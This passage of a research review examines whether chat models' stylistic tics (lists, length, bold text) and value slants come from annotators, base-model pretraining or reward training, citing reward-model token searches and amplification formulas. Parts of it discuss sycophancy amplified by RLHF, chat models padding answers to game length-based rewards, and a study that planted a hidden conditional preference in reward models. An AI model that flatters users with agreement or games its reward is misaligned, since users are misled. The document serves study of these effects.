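π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

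The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out. Among equally useful answers, training raises the pretrained model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is above 1, so likely answers become more likely. Suppose the pretrained model supports the family-leave mandate 60% of the time and opposes it 40% of the time, and both answers are equally useful to readers. The trained model then supports it 69% of the time if α/β is 1, and 88% if α/β is 4. The annotators need no opinion about family leave for this to happen, because their preference for familiar answers only strengthens a slant that the pretrained model already has.

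The simplest version of the claim that stylistic tics and value slants share a source is that both come from the annotators, and one finding about politics fits it well. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 favoured the same side of each policy issue at every stage of training, and that preference training changed only how strongly it did so.

To test for the bias itself, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair were rated equally correct, but the more typical one tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B measured typicality and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did, each with a margin of 0.07. However, a correct answer can still be awkward or incomplete, and a language model may also assign such an answer a lower probability, so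 some of this effect could be a sensible preference for better writing. The test also used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so one can't calculate how far training narrows a chat model just by putting 0.57 into the formula.

A preference for familiar text explains particular tics poorly. In Juzek and Ward's test, Llama's pretrained version hardly ever used "nuanced", so this preference should have made the word even rarer, but the word became far more common. The preference also doesn't explain why longer answers are favored, since every added token lowers an answer's total probability.

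Findings also differ on when chat models' writing narrows. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers and DPO reduced it, as one would expect if annotators were responsible. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) studied short stories written by two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. After instruction tuning, the stories were 9.2% and 24.9% less surprising per token, as measured by another family's pretrained model, and DPO produced no further drop. Liu's result concerns variety across answers, however, while this one concerns predictability within a single story. The effect of instruction tuning also seems to depend on the model and the data, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can either raise or lower diversity. But if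 much of the narrowing happens before any preference labels are used, annotators' liking for the familiar can't be the main cause.

### Haste, instructions and assertive answers

Poor working conditions could also affect both kinds of preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists several ways a label can fail to express what the annotator thinks. Annotators under time pressure judge by superficial features. When each answer has strengths and weaknesses, annotators judge by whichever aspect stands out. Annotators who are unsure but have to choose may pick an answer without preferring it.

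Haste readily explains why annotators prefer lists, which they can see without reading the answer. It can also affect how they compare political answers, because the position an answer takes may be what stands out. But haste only gives more weight to an annotator's first reaction, whether that favours the left or the right. A consistent slant still requires a pool of annotators that leans one way, or left-leaning and right-leaning answers that happen to differ in tone.

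Even conditions unrelated to the text can affect a reward model. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's chatbot arena, warns that users may rate a faster answer more highly whatever its content. Response time is not part of the reward model's input, so if the faster models in the arena also share a writing style, the reward model could learn to favor that style when users were responding to speed.

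Labelling instructions are another possible common cause, since the same document can cover both layout and sensitive topics. Vague instructions leave more to the annotator, and people who share values can still disagree about what "helpful" or "harmless" means. *Bridging the Gap* notes that underspecified instructions can lead annotators to judge a slightly different task from the intended one. Similarly, Lambert thinks sycophancy, verbosity and formatting habits all get into the data because developers don't think to cover them, but that verbosity and formatting habits are easier to detect and correct in training.

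Annotators' liking for assertive answers is another possible common cause, because it could make a model both sound confident and take sides. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected did 14 points worse, although this feature combines honest doubt with evasion. On Reddit, definitive answers did 8 points better. On PRISM's contentious topics, however, answers that asserted a definitive opinion did 8 points worse, and answers that refused to express any opinion did 14 points worse. These annotators wanted the model to engage with the question and stay balanced. Because they did not favor firm opinions, a general preference for assertiveness may explain overconfidence about facts but not political slant.

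### Where reward models depart from their annotators

The main objection to treating annotators as the common cause is that reward models don't simply reproduce annotators' choices. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, having more of a feature such as length or vagueness correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

Some divergence is expected. Movva and colleagues trained reward models on Community Alignment, and the best one with 8 billion parameters predicted 68.7% of unseen choices, compared with 68.6% for the best one with 3 billion. Since the much larger model did no better, the labels probably limit accuracy, because annotators disagree with one another and a single score can't match them all. But random disagreement can't explain why the correlation changes sign.

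One defense of the annotator explanation is that many features vary together in the pairs reward models learn from. If a response that mentions sustainability is also irrelevant, an annotator could reasonably reject it for its irrelevance, and the reward model could learn to penalize sustainability. The fault would then lie in how the model generalizes, though it would still start from the labels. This defense supports only the weaker claim that preference data are a source of both tics and slants, not the claim that annotators' own tastes explain them.

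Other cases don't fit even the weaker claim. Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left after training only on true and false statements. In Juzek and Ward's test, people favoured the overused words only 52.4% of the time, so either a very small preference grew much larger or something else caused the tic. The annotator explanation is strongest for lists, because annotators like them in nearly every dataset and the two answers in a large share of pairs differ in their use of lists. It is much weaker for political positions, where there are few labels and the starting network has its own leanings.

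### When a language model supplies the labels

A language model that labels preference pairs also favors certain styles and values. When one model labels an entire dataset, its preferences are not averaged with those of other annotators, and replacing it with another model can change both the stylistic and the value preferences in the labels at once. In this respect, the premise that annotators are a common cause fits model labels better than human ones.

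Model judges have well-documented stylistic biases. Nik Khah and Bahreini review studies in which judges favoured answers shown in one position regardless of content, preferred longer answers, and preferred their own writing and that of related models. Judges seem to prefer their own writing largely because they favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. A model judge may therefore show typicality bias even more directly than a person does, because its own probabilities define which text is typical.

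Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to find out when models acquire a preference for predictable stories. They had the pretrained, instruction-tuned and DPO-trained versions of OLMo-2 and Zephyr judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family, and measured how strongly each version favored the more predictable story. This preference barely changed with training. By their estimate, it could have grown by at most 2.7 percentage points on an average pair, or about 5 on the pairs that differed most. The pretrained OLMo-2 already had a preference of about 2.6 points, while the pretrained Zephyr had none that was clearly different from zero. Training did make the judgments depend more on a story's length and on which story came first.

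So the same judge can acquire preferences at different stages of training. OLMo-2's slight preference for predictable stories was present after pretraining, while its sensitivity to length grew later. The study used small models that judged fiction on only ten prompts, and it didn't test political or moral preferences. Still, it shows why tracing a chat model's trait to its annotator is an incomplete explanation when the annotator is a language model. A full explanation would also establish whether the annotator got each preference from pretraining or from its own later training, which may have included human labels.

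Written principles complicate this further. In Constitutional AI, a principle tells the judge model which answer to prefer. If the principle concerns harm and doesn't cover layout, the people who wrote it help decide the values, while the judge's habits presumably decide between a list and a paragraph. The two kinds of preference would then have partly different sources, even though the same model supplies every label. In data such as Olmo 3's, the stronger model's answer wins by design, so the label doesn't depend on any judge's taste.

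Labels from a model also make it harder to separate the annotator's influence from the base model's. If the judge and the chat model share a base model, they may share its slants, and the judge's labels would reinforce positions the chat model already favours. Replacing the judge with another from the same family would leave the slant in place, even though the labels had helped to strengthen it.

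## The base model as a rival source

Researchers can measure the base model's influence on a reward model by training different base models on the same preference pairs and comparing the resulting reward models. If the labels alone determined a reward model's preferences, these models would prefer the same answers.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2's about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. Sorting the tokens by score shows the reward model's best and worst one-token answers without anyone having to choose candidates in advance.

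The study applied the method to ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. One developer had trained a Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama-based one with 3 billion on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model and to fragments of code in the Llama-based model.

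To see how much the base model matters in general, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked the tokens, then checked whether pairs with the same base were more alike. The choice of base accounted for just over a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27).

That figure comes from a regression on the base model alone. When leaderboard position was added, position had a coefficient of 0.69 and the base model only 0.05. But three of the four Gemma-based models held positions 2, 3 and 5, while all six Llama-based ones were between 10 and 20. Position and base model are therefore correlated, and ten models are too few to separate their effects.

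### Agency and communion

In the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues used a statistical test instead of reading word lists. They took a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency words, which concern a person's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friends"). They put 54 versions of the question to the same ten reward models, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

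On the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the question about the worst thing, as one would expect if they reflect values. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread). If both groups were normally distributed, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a good deal.

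Llama-based models favour agency only relative to Gemma-based ones. The ten highest-scoring tokens for Llama-based models included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

The researchers also tested a second dictionary, which covers five moral themes. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. On authority, loyalty and sanctity, models with the same base ranked the words higher under both questions. A reward model that valued loyalty should rank it low as the worst thing ever, so these three results look more like a preference for certain words than like values, and the evidence on agency and communion is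 stronger.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If reward models inherit this difference, the language models they start from should already have it. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions differed in the same way as the reward models, with Llama ranking agency words higher and Gemma ranking communion words higher.

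A second method uses the implicit reward from DPO, which depends on the log ratio of two models' probabilities. With Gemma and Llama as the two models, one can treat this log ratio as a reward model and look at the tokens it scores highest and lowest.

The plain ratio gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would use. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a trillion, the log ratio is 6.9. That is the same as for a word that one model uses in half its answers and the other in one of 2,000. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

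score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p).

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. If Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 10%, the score is −0.63, while a token that neither model would use scores almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition". When they used the measure to compare the copy with the original, all ten words ranked at the top.

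A further comparison paired instruction-tuned Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. Because all these models were instruction-tuned, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of Google's and Meta's later training. The direct evidence about pretraining comes from one pair of small models.

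*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separates the two stages better, in an experiment on other traits. Two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, were each trained on their own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds each time. The resulting models were tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where a number mentioned in a question pulls the answer toward it. The experiment compared how alike the models were when they shared a pretrained model and when they shared instruction data. Its main measure is near 0 when a grouping explains nothing and 1 when the groups are tight and far apart. It was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups.

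The pretrained model clearly mattered more, though 0.104 still indicates a loose grouping. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the text may not be the cause, and cognitive biases are not moral values. But the result makes it more believable that the difference between Llama and Gemma survived instruction tuning, rather than disappearing and then returning.

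### Training on identical preference pairs

The ten public reward models differed in more than their bases, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both with the same settings and data. The data was either Skywork's collection (about 77,000 pairs) or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each reward model after every 1,000 training steps and ran the token search on it.

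Preference training on the Skywork data pulled the two reward models toward each other over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, after which the remaining gap persisted. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

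Training on more pairs narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma models, whichever collection the pairs came from. The models ended up close together only with about 100,000 pairs or more, which is more than the whole Skywork collection. Extra training steps didn't narrow the gap. One likely reason is that training went through the Skywork data twice at 16 pairs per step, so the first 4,000 steps covered most of the pairs once. Later steps mainly repeated comparisons the reward model could already predict.

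In two cases, even that much data did not close the gap. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not shrink during training on the Skywork data, and it remained after 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback. Public reward models from another project also kept a wide gap between their Llama and Gemma versions after more than 630,000 pairs. That project's method adds a loss term that preserves the starting network's ability to generate text. This may also preserve its values, so the case is weak evidence of how much data ordinary training needs. The "LOVE" and "freedom" examples come from the same project, so they are less typical than the averages over ten models.

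These results contrast with those of Kumar and colleagues, whose reward models started with different preferences about race and sex and came to agree after training on Reddit comments. This may be because labels override the base model where the data contain many relevant comparisons. Personal statements are common in Reddit comments, and voters may have reacted to them often, but few preference pairs set "Love" against "Freedom".

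Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar persistence in chat models. They studied how a model balances honesty and kindness. In one test, somebody has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five, and the model has to choose what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The researchers fitted the choices to a formula developed for human politeness:

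utility = ω_inf · information + ω_soc · kindness + ω_pre · impression.

The last term covers how the speaker wants to come across, and the three weights show what the model prioritizes. A fourth number, φ, is the balance the speaker wants to be seen as striking, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information).

One study trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of about 7 and 8 billion parameters on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using both DPO and PPO, for eight combinations in all. The weights the models gave to different values changed most in the first quarter of training. As expected, UltraFeedback raised the weight on information and HH-RLHF raised the weight on kindness. But Qwen models gave more weight to information than Llama models throughout, and their profiles did not converge.

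φ was the exception. Under PPO, all four combinations of model and data ended near 0.7, while under DPO the Qwen models ended near 1 and the Llama models lower. All the PPO runs used one reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3. A shared reward model might pull chat models with different bases toward a common balance, in which case the reward model's base would matter as well as the chat model's. But φ is only one of four numbers, and Murthy and colleagues point out that ArmoRM had learned from parts of both datasets and that training was short. They also first trained every model to imitate the chosen answers, which may have reduced the differences between bases.

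### Objections and replies

One-word answers are a weakness of the study, since users rarely ask for them. Christian and colleagues reply that the result holds across 54 wordings of the question, but this shows only that the wording doesn't matter much. They also reply that the 2025 paper found similar patterns in longer answers, using an algorithm that swaps tokens one at a time to raise the score. Those two- and three-token answers come from a single Gemma-based reward model, so they don't address the comparison between bases. No one has tested whether a Llama-based reward model would prefer a paragraph about independence to one about friendship.

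The reward models they trained were also small, at 2 and 3 billion parameters. They reply that the ten public models range from 2 to 27 billion. But three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion, so that comparison can't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of size. The 21 pairings are better evidence that the difference persists at larger sizes, though they are pairings of language models rather than reward models.

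The researchers answer the objection that they studied only two dimensions of value by pointing to differences they also found on five moral themes, but only one of the five clearly behaved like a value, which weakens their reply. None of the dimensions is political. People on the left and the right both appeal to freedom, so we can't infer from a reward model's preference for that word which side of the family-leave question it would favour. For politics, the better evidence of inheritance is still Fulay and colleagues' finding that reward models leaned left after training only on facts.

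Comparing base models also detects only what differs between them. If Llama, Gemma and Qwen all learned the same slant from similar web text, reward models built on them would all have it, and the comparison would show no gap. The method therefore probably underestimates how much reward models inherit from their base models.

Some slants that appear with both bases may still come from the preference data. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings of more than 7,000 Wikipedia items with rankings from a website where people vote between pairs of them. Voters ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it about 6,591st on average. Words for minority groups were also among the lowest-scoring tokens for both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based model described above. The researchers suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected answers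 when developers train for harmlessness, so reward models learn to penalize the words themselves. They didn't check the training data. If they are right, some value slants come from the base model and others from preference training, and a developer would have to examine each one separately.

### Whether style is inherited too

Christian and colleagues write in their conclusion that RLHF deals effectively with style and tone but leaves the base model's values in place. They didn't test the claim about style. The usual evidence for it is that some habits appear only after pretraining. For example, Llama's Instruct version uses some words far more often than its Base version does.

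But a trait can appear late and still depend on pretraining, as it does in two of Itzhak and colleagues' models. Itzhak and colleagues measured how much a conclusion's believability affects whether a model accepts a valid argument for it. A positive score means the model has the same bias as people, and a negative score means it has the opposite bias.

| Model | Pretrained only | After instruction tuning |
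|---|---|---|
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.32 |

Neither pretrained model had a noticeable bias. Yet when the researchers swapped the instruction data, most T5 models still ended with a positive score and most OLMo models with a negative one. Something in the pretrained model determined the direction of the bias that tuning brought out. The overuse of "nuanced" could arise the same way. Testing this would require giving two pretrained models the same tuning data and checking whether they overuse the same words. Juzek and Ward instead compared stages within a single model.

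The comparison between Gemma and Llama provides a little evidence about layout. On the question about the greatest thing ever, the token that most distinguished Gemma 2 2B from Llama 3.2 3B was the Markdown sign for bold text, ahead of "Love". The table gives the weighted scores for the same Llama model against three sizes of Gemma. Negative scores mean Gemma uses the token more.

| Token | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
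|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| "Love" | −0.39 | −0.62 | −0.64 |
| Bold sign | −0.51 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

The difference in formatting almost disappears in the larger Gemma models, while the difference in values grows. This fits the idea that a family of models can share values without sharing a formatting style. But one-word answers leave little to format, so the pattern might not hold for ordinary answers.

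The 2025 paper also lists the most probable first tokens for five pretrained and five instruction-tuned Gemma models. The bold sign is near the top for four of the tuned models and none of the pretrained ones, which suggests that Gemma learned it during tuning. But "Love" also rose, coming first in one pretrained model and four tuned ones. The researchers also had to prompt the two kinds of model differently. The lists therefore don't show that the formatting came from tuning and the values from pretraining.

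One preference about wording does look inherited. Christian and colleagues found that eight of the ten reward models gave higher scores to more common English words as answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Positive words tend to be common, so the researchers also adjusted for how positive each word is, and five of the ten still showed the effect. They suspect that it comes from the base model, which was trained to predict likely words. Annotators who like familiar text could produce the same effect, and the study's results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

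*One Bias After Another* reports that reward models also favour the style of particular models. A reward model might score text from its own family higher because that text is familiar to the network, much as language models used as judges prefer text that they can easily predict. Or it might have learned the preference from training pairs in which one model's answers usually won. Scoring the same answers with reward models trained on the same data but built on different base models would distinguish these explanations. If each reward model preferred the style of its own family, the preference would come from the base model. If they all preferred the same family, it would more likely come from the training data.

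The Skywork-V2 results are mixed. The Qwen- and Llama-based models differ in how much style affects their accuracy, but they penalize "I'm not entirely sure" about equally. The case for inherited values rests on controlled training runs, and nobody has reported equivalent runs for style. Filling that gap would not be expensive, because Christian and colleagues have published checkpoints from their training runs, which other researchers could test for a preference for lists, length and bold text. If the Llama- and Gemma-based models started with different layout preferences but converged after a few thousand steps, while their gap on agency and communion remained, style would depend less on the base model than values do.

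### What a difference would mean for the shared-source claim

If style depends on the labels and values depend on the base model, it is wrong to attribute those values to preference training and its annotators, as the shared-source claim does. A developer who hired new annotators could get rid of unwanted lists, but the preference for "Freedom" or "Love" would remain much the same. To change that preference, the developer would have to start from another base model or collect far more data. If style were also inherited from the base model, tics and slants would share a source, but that source would be pretraining, so the claim would still be wrong about the training stage.

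A difference in persistence wouldn't prove that reward models learn style and values differently, though. Preference pairs differ in layout far more often than in agency or communion, so training on the labels may correct the base model's layout preferences sooner. In that case, one learning process would produce both kinds of preference, and the base model would influence values more because the labels provide less information about them.

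Researchers could test this by adding enough preference pairs that directly compare agency with communion to match the number that differ in layout, then training Llama- and Gemma-based reward models on the combined data. If the gap in values then closed as fast as the gap in layout, the persistence that Christian and colleagues found would be due to a shortage of relevant labels. If the gap in values stayed open, values would be harder to change than style even with equal evidence, and the mechanism version of the claim would also be in doubt.

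## How training on rewards carries and magnifies a preference

A chat model trained on a reward model's scores can pick up any preference in them, whether the reward model got it from annotators or from its base model. Training can also make the preference much stronger, especially when the KL penalty is weak (a low β).

### From a small bonus to a common feature

Suppose a share p of the chat model's answers to a prompt have some feature, and the reward model gives those answers a bonus b. Suppose also that the feature is otherwise unrelated to reward, so that the rest of the score varies in the same way among answers with and without it. At the optimum, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The rest of the score then contributes the same factor to both groups and cancels, which leaves

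share after training = p · exp(b/β) / (p · exp(b/β) + 1 − p).

The examples below illustrate the formula and aren't measurements of any model.

| Share before | Bonus | β | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 94% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60% |
| 1% | 0.096 | 0.05 | 6% |

The bonus of 0.096 in the last row matches the 52.4% preference in Juzek and Ward's test of overused words. Even this slight preference makes the feature about six times as common.

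Some developers train in several rounds and replace the frozen copy of the starting model with the latest chat model after each round. Each round then multiplies the feature's odds by exp(b/β). In the first example, the feature would go from 10% to 23% after one round, 45% after two and 69% after three. A penalty that looks strong in any single round can therefore allow a large change over several rounds.

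Real training runs can also stop well short of the optimum. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers planted a preference in reward models that applied only to prompts with a certain kind of document. The planted bonus averaged 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, while the matching signal in the trained chat models was about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% to 23% as large. These percentages don't show whether training magnified or shrank the preference, because a bonus in reward and a change in behaviour are on different scales. By the formula, a bonus of 0.48 would raise a feature from 10% to 18% of answers if β were about 0.7, and to 93% if β were 0.1.

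### Features that accompany other qualities

Few features are unrelated to everything else a reward model scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what happens in general. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's answers that have the feature, m₀ the same average over those that don't, and Z the average over all of them. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty strength.) Then

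change in share = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, whether or not the reward model rewards it directly. If the most thorough answers also tend to be lists, a reward for thoroughness makes lists more common even when the reward model ignores layout. The same can happen with politics, as when Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on helpfulness in their reward, left the political weights alone, and found that some of their chat models gave more liberal answers.

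Because m₁ and m₀ are averages of an exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose all answers without the feature score 0. Of the answers with it, nine in ten score −0.5 and one in ten scores 1, so the feature lowers the average score. If 10% of answers have the feature before training, its share falls to 8% when β is 1 but rises to 62% when β is 0.2, because the weaker penalty lets the chat model produce the few high-scoring answers much more often. A test that compares only average scores with and without a feature can therefore be wrong about whether training makes the feature more or less common.

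When the penalty is strong, the average reward is a good guide, and Shapira and colleagues tested whether it also works in practice. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

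This supports the mechanism for sycophancy, at least when the reward selects among finished answers. It adds to earlier work on how RLHF strengthens sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues describe that work as mostly observational and unable to separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

### How often a preference can show

Training on rewards applies the same arithmetic to a preference for bullet points as to a preference for a position on family leave. The two preferences differ in how often the chat model has an opportunity to show them.

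Suppose lists and support for mandatory family leave each appear in 50% of the answers that could contain them, each receives a reward bonus of 0.5, and β is 0.2. Training raises both rates to 92%. In a set of 1,000 answers where all could contain a list but only ten are about family leave, that adds about 420 lists and about four answers in favour of the mandate. Someone who asks about family leave will still get a supportive answer 92% of the time.

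How often a preference can affect a response also matters during training, because a run has a limited number of steps. Most steps involve prompts where the chat model could write a list but has no occasion to take a political stance. A slant on a rare topic therefore depends more on what the model generalizes from other topics. In theory, the optimum for a prompt doesn't depend on how rare the prompt is, because the reward and the penalty are both averaged over prompts.

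### Evidence from length and formatting

Researchers have traced stylistic preferences from the reward into the chat model since at least 2023. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train models based on Llama 7B on three kinds of preference data: human comparisons of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and automatically generated pairs of dialogue (RLCD). Both reward and output length rose in all three cases.

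To separate the two, the researchers grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared rewards within each group. Any improvement within a group can't come from the answers getting longer.

| Data | Average length, in tokens | Total gain in reward | Share of the gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 0.94 | 27% |
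| Stack | 203 to 257 | 0.89 | 53% |

On WebGPT, almost the whole gain in reward came from longer answers, and only 2% came from other changes. That figure is rough because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. In a second run with a stronger KL penalty, other changes accounted for 15% of the gain. On Stack, the answers were already close to the maximum length, so the chat model had less to gain from making them longer.

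Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length. They had language models stand in for annotators and compare the resulting answers with those of the instruction-tuned starting model. The stand-ins preferred the answers trained for length 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the real reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. Judging by this test, the reward models had taught the chat models little that a length target couldn't. But the stand-ins may favour long answers themselves, in which case the test can't detect other improvements very well.

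Training on length also changed other features of the answers. The longest of eight answers from the starting model did worse than the length-trained model's answers on all three datasets, even though it was longer on WebGPT and RLCD. Removing the KL penalty also made the length-trained models worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages padding by repetition, so the chat model has to lengthen its answers in other ways, such as by adding description.

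As the formula would suggest, tripling the KL penalty on the ordinary reward cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, close to the 100 it started from. On the other two datasets, the same change barely changed length. So a developer can't count on β alone to control a tic, even one as simple as length.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) traced a preference for formatting from labels to a chat model. They took up to 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted those that contained the formatting under test. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had a list or bold text and the rejected answer was the same text without that formatting. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer.

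| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers the list | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, was enough to turn near indifference to lists into a clear preference. So few pairs were enough because the two responses in each pair differed only in formatting, the formatted one was always preferred, and Zhang and colleagues had removed any examples with the opposite preference. In ordinary data, where lists sometimes lose and responses differ in many respects, 100 pairs would presumably matter much less.

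The result suggests that annotators' politics could matter a good deal even though only about 2% of Olmo 3's DPO data is political. If a reward model can learn a preference from 0.14% of its data, 2% could be enough, provided the same side is usually preferred. A political position is harder to learn from a few examples than bold text, though, because it has no single visible marker.

The chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct already used lists and bold text often, and DPO made both more common whichever reward model ranked its answers. Deleting the formatted examples from a reward model's training data didn't prevent the increase.

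In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 8B that used less formatting. They compared one round of DPO with three rounds on the same total number of prompts, and with PPO. Repeated DPO and PPO both increased formatting more than a single round did. The researchers attribute this to formatting being easier to change than content is to improve when a model keeps generating new answers during training. Since they also updated the frozen copy after every round, the compounding described earlier could account for part of the difference. Most of these runs used a reward model trained with 0.7% added pairs for bold text and 1.4% for lists, but some repeated DPO runs used smaller amounts.

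### Style features and honesty features inside a model

Counting lists in a chat model's answers shows that style has changed, but not how much preference training relied on style to reach its goal. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Anatomy of Alignment* by applying sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used on preference data, to a model's internal state. Many of the resulting features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as code comments or legal terms. Ferrao and colleagues left the weights of two Gemma 2 models unchanged and trained a small added network that could only turn these features up or down.

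The added network was trained on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses neither a frozen copy of the starting model nor a KL penalty. A language model classified the features by their descriptions. Style features concern formatting, lists and punctuation, while the paper's "alignment" features concern honesty, safety and ethics. The first table gives each kind's share of all active features.

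| Model | Style, before and after | Honesty, safety and ethics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 19% to 50% | 23% to 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% to 42% | 19% to 9% |

A feature can be active without being useful, so Ferrao and colleagues also cancelled the changes to one kind of feature at a time and measured the preference loss. A higher loss means the model is worse at predicting the preferred answers.

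| Model | All changes kept | Honesty, safety and ethics changes cancelled | Style changes cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

Style mattered more in both models. Cancelling the style changes in the smaller model undid more than half of the improvement from its starting loss of 6.99, while cancelling the other changes undid almost none of it. The preferences in UltraFeedback, which come from a language model, therefore seem much easier to satisfy through style than through honesty or safety.

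The experiment is better evidence of what the preference data reward than of how a normal chat model turns out, so it does not show that ordinary preference training makes a chat model less honest. Scores on TruthfulQA rose slightly in both models even as the honesty, safety and ethics features became less active. The trained models also wrote badly. The larger one's score on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero, and its win rate in a test of general answers fell from 35% to 0.2%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that, without a KL penalty, the added network pushed style features to extremes and overwrote the content.

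The comparison also doesn't cover political positions, because a feature for a value such as honesty doesn't represent a stance such as support for family leave. The language model's sorting of the features also matched people's only moderately well. The same method could compare style with political stance if researchers labelled features for each side of an issue.

### From a slanted reward to a slanted chat model

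There is less evidence that training carries value slants into chat models than that it carries stylistic tics. In the clearest experiments on value slants, researchers introduced the slant themselves. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, used political weights to move three chat models to the right.

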